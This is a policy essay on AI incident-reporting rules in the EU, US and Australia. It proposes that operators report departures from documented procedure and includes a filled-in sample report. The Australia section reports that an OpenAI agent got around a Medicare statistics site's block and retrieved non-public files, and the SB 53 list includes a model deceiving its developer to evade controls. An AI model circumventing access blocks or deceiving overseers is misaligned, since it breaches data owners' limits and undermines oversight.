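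According to Holistic AI's *Article 2*, the Act excludes military, defence and national security systems only if they have no other use, whether a government or a company runs them. If a police force used a military system to investigate burglaries, that use would come under the Act.

Suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Commission has said that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That removes one reason for a company not to report, and operators would need a similar assurance.

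### Rules in the United States

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, that results in death or injury
- loss of control over a model that results in death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

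Only deception can trigger a report before anyone is hurt. The Office of Emergency Services must also take reports from the public, so an operator could file one. But a moderator or caseworker will almost never see these kinds of incidents.

An April 2025 OMB memorandum requires federal agencies to provide monitoring, human oversight and ways for users to give feedback for high-impact AI systems. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum does not cover national security systems or set up a general scheme for reporting incidents.

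The cybersecurity rules are much stricter. An agency must notify the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within an hour of its security team identifying a breach. That requirement would cover a hacker who altered a caseworker's risk scores, but not a supervisor who told staff to accept every score.

The Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices, which include some AI software, come closer to covering actual use because they count user error among the causes of a reportable event. Manufacturers must also report near misses in which a device malfunctioned and would probably cause death or serious injury if it did so again. But hospitals have to report only deaths and serious injuries, so a hospital whose staff stopped checking an AI tool's readings would not have to report anything until a patient died or was seriously injured.

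### The OECD framework and the public database

The OECD has the broadest definitions. It defines an AI incident as any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as any event that could plausibly lead to harm. Routine nominal review could therefore count as a hazard before it had hurt anyone.

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 criteria for describing an event. It is a template for governments and creates no duties. The European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance that it seeks to align EU monitoring with the framework wherever possible, but Article 73 still covers only incidents that have already led to one of the listed results.

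The AI Incident Database also has no legal powers. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors build the entries largely from published reports. Its entry on Lavender includes The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), so readers can compare the officers' accounts with the army's denial. Both are in the database because newspapers published them first. The officers dated the army's reliance on Lavender to October 2023, but the story appeared only in April 2024, so the editors had nothing to enter for more than five months. The OECD's incident monitor has the same delay because it also gathers its material from the news.

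### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set the agent to research government spending on skin medicines in Victoria. When the site blocked the agent, the agent got around the block and retrieved non-public files. The government believes the agent did not access any personal information.

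OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what followed, using emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, kept for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A legal deadline might have made OpenAI write sooner, but it would not have made Services Australia read the email any faster.

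In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the main recommendation on reporting, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This would include cyber incidents that AI agents cause and "misaligned behaviour", meaning a model acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

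EconoTimes points out that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless described the planned reporting as "mandatory", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that a new regulator could penalise AI companies that do not notify the government "rapidly". The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) suggested in September that the deadline might resemble an existing 72-hour rule for firms that suffer an intrusion. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

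Another recommendation, more promising for operators, is that the government explore ways to encourage reports of near misses, such as protections for AI developers "and others" who disclose them. The model is Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how the government can use what a company tells its cyber agencies about an attack. These restrictions resemble pilots' use immunity. "Others" could include a caseworker, but the government has not said so.

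Services Australia's predecessor ran the Robodebt scheme. A duty to report misaligned behaviour would probably not have covered it, because the software averaged people's incomes exactly as officials had specified.

### Six cases under the AI incident rules

The table applies these rules to six systems. Answers marked "Hypothetical" assume that today's rules were fully in force at the time and, for systems outside the EU, that the AI Act applied there. Other law, such as insurance law or the law of war, may have imposed separate duties.

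| System | Would the rules have required a report? | From whom | Before or after the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Hypothetical: no, because the Act excludes military use | Nobody | Neither |
| PxDx | Hypothetical: probably not, because matching codes by fixed rules is not AI | Nobody | Neither |
| Robodebt | Hypothetical: not as built, because averaging is not AI. An AI version that raised unlawful debts might have qualified | The department, as both supplier and deployer | After |
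| Unit 8200's use of Azure | Hypothetical: no, because storage is not AI and the use was military | Nobody | Neither |
| Minab | No. SB 53 was in force, but on the known facts the strike was not a critical safety incident | Nobody | Neither |
| CAAPI | Hypothetical: probably not, because a delay of a few days is not a serious incident | Nobody | Neither |

Under the rules, none of these cases would clearly have required a report before the harm occurred. Only an AI version of Robodebt might have required one at all, and the department would have had to report itself.

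Three of the systems fall outside the EU's rules because their use was military. Location alone would not have exempted Unit 8200's archive, because it was stored on servers in the Netherlands. PxDx and Robodebt fall outside the rules because they are simple automation. Excluding simple automation makes sense in a law about AI, but a doctor who signs denials without reading them is doing the same thing whether or not the software that produced the list counts as AI.

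### Reporting the practice itself

A better scheme would require a report whenever an AI system's use departs from its documented use, whether or not anyone was harmed. Operators can see such departures themselves, but they often never learn about any resulting harm.

Staff everywhere adjust procedures, so the reporting trigger needs a threshold. A departure from procedure would count if it was routine or ordered by a manager, and if it also weakened a check on the system's output, served an undeclared purpose or hid human work behind a claim of automation. A caseworker who skips one file because of a fire alarm would not have to report it, but a team that has skipped files every day since March would.

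Operators could report voluntarily. The deployer would have to report within 15 days of a manager's learning about the departure, the same limit the EU sets for most serious incidents. The form would be short:

1. What is the stated procedure, and which document contains it?
2. What do people do instead, and since when?
3. How long does a case take?
4. How often do people override the system?
5. Who ordered or encouraged the change?

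The answers about time and overrides are easy to compare with logs. The last question helps distinguish a careless employee from a bad instruction.

Incident reports should go to a body independent of anyone who runs or sells the systems. It would need the power to demand logs and interview staff. For classified work, it would need a separate unit with security clearances, a channel on the classified network and the right to go directly to a legislative committee. The Medicare email shows that it would also need someone who reads every report promptly and knows who can pause a system. Finding qualified staff may be difficult. After the government announced its reforms, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?"

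Operators who reported would have the same use immunity as pilots, and it would bind their employer. If they reported before an investigation began, they would also avoid punishment for the shortcut itself, as long as a target, an instruction or common practice had made it routine. This waiver would not cover falsified records or deliberate harm. People whose cases were affected could still have them reopened and sue the deployer.

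Binding private employers would require legislation. The AI Act lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, so a national parliament could probably pass it without waiting for the EU. A targeting officer in the armed forces would get a weaker promise than a caseworker, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute grave breaches.

Each year the body should also pick operators at random from staff lists and ask them the same questions it asks volunteers. These interviews would help protect volunteers, because a visit from an investigator would no longer suggest that somebody had complained.

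The body would request the whole team's logs from before and after the alleged change, so that the request did not point to one person. It would have to act quickly, because the AI Act will require deployers to keep logs for at least six months, after which they could lawfully delete them unless another law required longer. A report should therefore suspend deletion.

Each reporter would get a case code to read investigators' questions and answer them anonymously. The aviation scheme cannot ask reporters further questions once it has returned the identification strip. The EU's Whistleblower Directive already requires employers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and normally to give feedback within three months, and the same limits would suit this scheme. If investigators confirmed that practice had departed from the stated procedure, the deployer would have to restore the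 procedure or correct the document, including any public register entry.

### One report, filled in

Suppose that software at an invented benefits agency flags payments as possibly fraudulent, and caseworkers decide whether to stop them. One caseworker files this report:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Stated procedure | Manual, section 4.2: open the claimant's file and check two documents before stopping a payment. The public register says a trained officer reviews every case. |
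| Actual procedure | Since 2 March we have stopped the payment unless the claimant has already phoned. I open about one file in 20. |
| Time per case | About one minute. In February it was about six. |
| Overrides | About 1 case in 100. In February it was about 1 in 8. |
| Who ordered the change | My team leader, at a meeting on 27 February, when our daily target rose from 60 cases to 360. I have seen nothing in writing. |
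| How I know | I do this myself and have watched two colleagues do it. I don't know about other offices. |
| Records that could confirm it | File-opening times, the target on the team's dashboard, the meeting invitation. |
| Known harm | None. We don't hear what happens to the claimants. |

The answers are consistent, since 60 cases at six minutes and 360 cases at one minute both take six hours. The body would request the February and March logs for all 12 caseworkers on the team. If the caseworkers had opened nearly every file in February and about 5% in March, that would confirm most of the report without identifying its author.

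The override rates give a first estimate of the harm. The team now decides 12 × 360 = 4,320 cases a day. If one flag in eight is still wrong and the caseworkers correct only one case in 100, they wrongly stop 12.5% − 1% = 11.5% of the payments, or about 500 a day. This assumes that the February overrides were right and the flags have not improved since.

To test the estimate, experienced officers from another office could re-examine 200 randomly chosen stopped payments from March without knowing why the first caseworker stopped them. If they found 23 mistakes, the true error rate among stopped payments would probably lie between 8% and 17%. The agency would then have good reason to reopen the rest.

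The author knew of no harm, and no model had malfunctioned. Under the EU's rules, the same facts might go unreported until the agency had infringed claimants' rights and someone had noticed.

### What the design would have caught

Lavender and PxDx suit the form best. B. and the former Cigna doctors could describe what they did and how little time it took, and the official procedure in each case called for more. An Israeli officer could have filed a report in the third week of the war, though that makes two large assumptions, that a recipient with security clearance existed and that the officer trusted it.

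The case of Unit 8200 is less clear. If commanders had approved the archive of calls, it violated only Microsoft's terms, and an Israeli recipient of a report might have seen nothing to correct. Microsoft's engineers would have been better placed to report it to a recipient outside Israel.

The form would probably have missed the worst of Robodebt. Income averaging was the department's stated policy, so staff who raised false debts were following the procedure. That case fits much better under the EU's duty to warn about systems that are dangerous when staff follow the instructions, and a good law would need both triggers.

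At Veterans Affairs, claims processors could have reported wrong categories, but only Oguntade's analysis revealed the delay. In Minab, the vetting that might have saved the school was optional, so skipping it may not have violated any procedure. An analyst might have reported that colleagues were leaving old entries unchecked, but the school's entry had to be corrected in the target database, and an outside body could not do that.

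### Objections and replies

Handling the reports would take fairly little staff time. If 2% of an agency's 2,000 operators each filed one report a year, and each report took 20 hours to investigate, the investigations would take 800 hours. Interviewing 100 random operators for three hours each would bring the total to 1,100 hours, less than one full-time job. Fixing the problems they report could take far more. The invented benefits agency would need 72 caseworkers instead of 12 to give all 4,320 daily cases six minutes each. It had publicly promised that review, and claimants were being harmed by the lack of it. If the agency can't afford the staff, it can flag fewer payments or admit that most flagged payments aren't checked.

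Some reports will be false, through malice or misunderstanding. They do limited damage if investigators start by only requesting logs, because careful reviewers will usually be cleared by their records. Investigators should not publish names or recommend discipline on one person's word, and the immunity should not protect a deliberate lie. If no logs exist, investigators may have to leave the matter unresolved.

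Armed forces would worry most about leaks. The form reduces that risk because it covers procedures, so an officer can report 20-second reviews without naming a target or an informant. Classified reports would stay on the classified network, but they would still be valuable to a foreign spy because they would list an army's weakest procedures in one place. Armed forces would have to weigh that risk against the leaks to journalists that a trusted channel could prevent.

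Operators could game the scheme by filing reports just to escape punishment, as the FAA's head feared pilots would. Restricting the waiver to shortcuts that managers ordered or colleagues also took would exclude operators who were merely lazy. Deployers could do more damage by rewriting their manuals. If a manual says only that an officer will "consider" each case, a 20-second glance is not a departure from it. Investigators should therefore compare the practice with earlier versions of the manual and with public statements, and treat an unannounced weakening as a departure. If an agency announces 20-second reviews, courts and voters at least know about them. If the manual is secret, only the cleared recipient could judge whether it had been weakened.

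Managers might also coach staff before the interviews. Interviewers could make coaching less effective by giving short notice, meeting staff in private away from the office, and asking about their last shift. If five people describe a six-minute review in identical words, the interviewer should check how long their files were open. A determined manager could get around that check by telling staff to leave files open while they work on something else. Planting errors in some files, such as another claimant's documents, would show whether staff were reviewing them.
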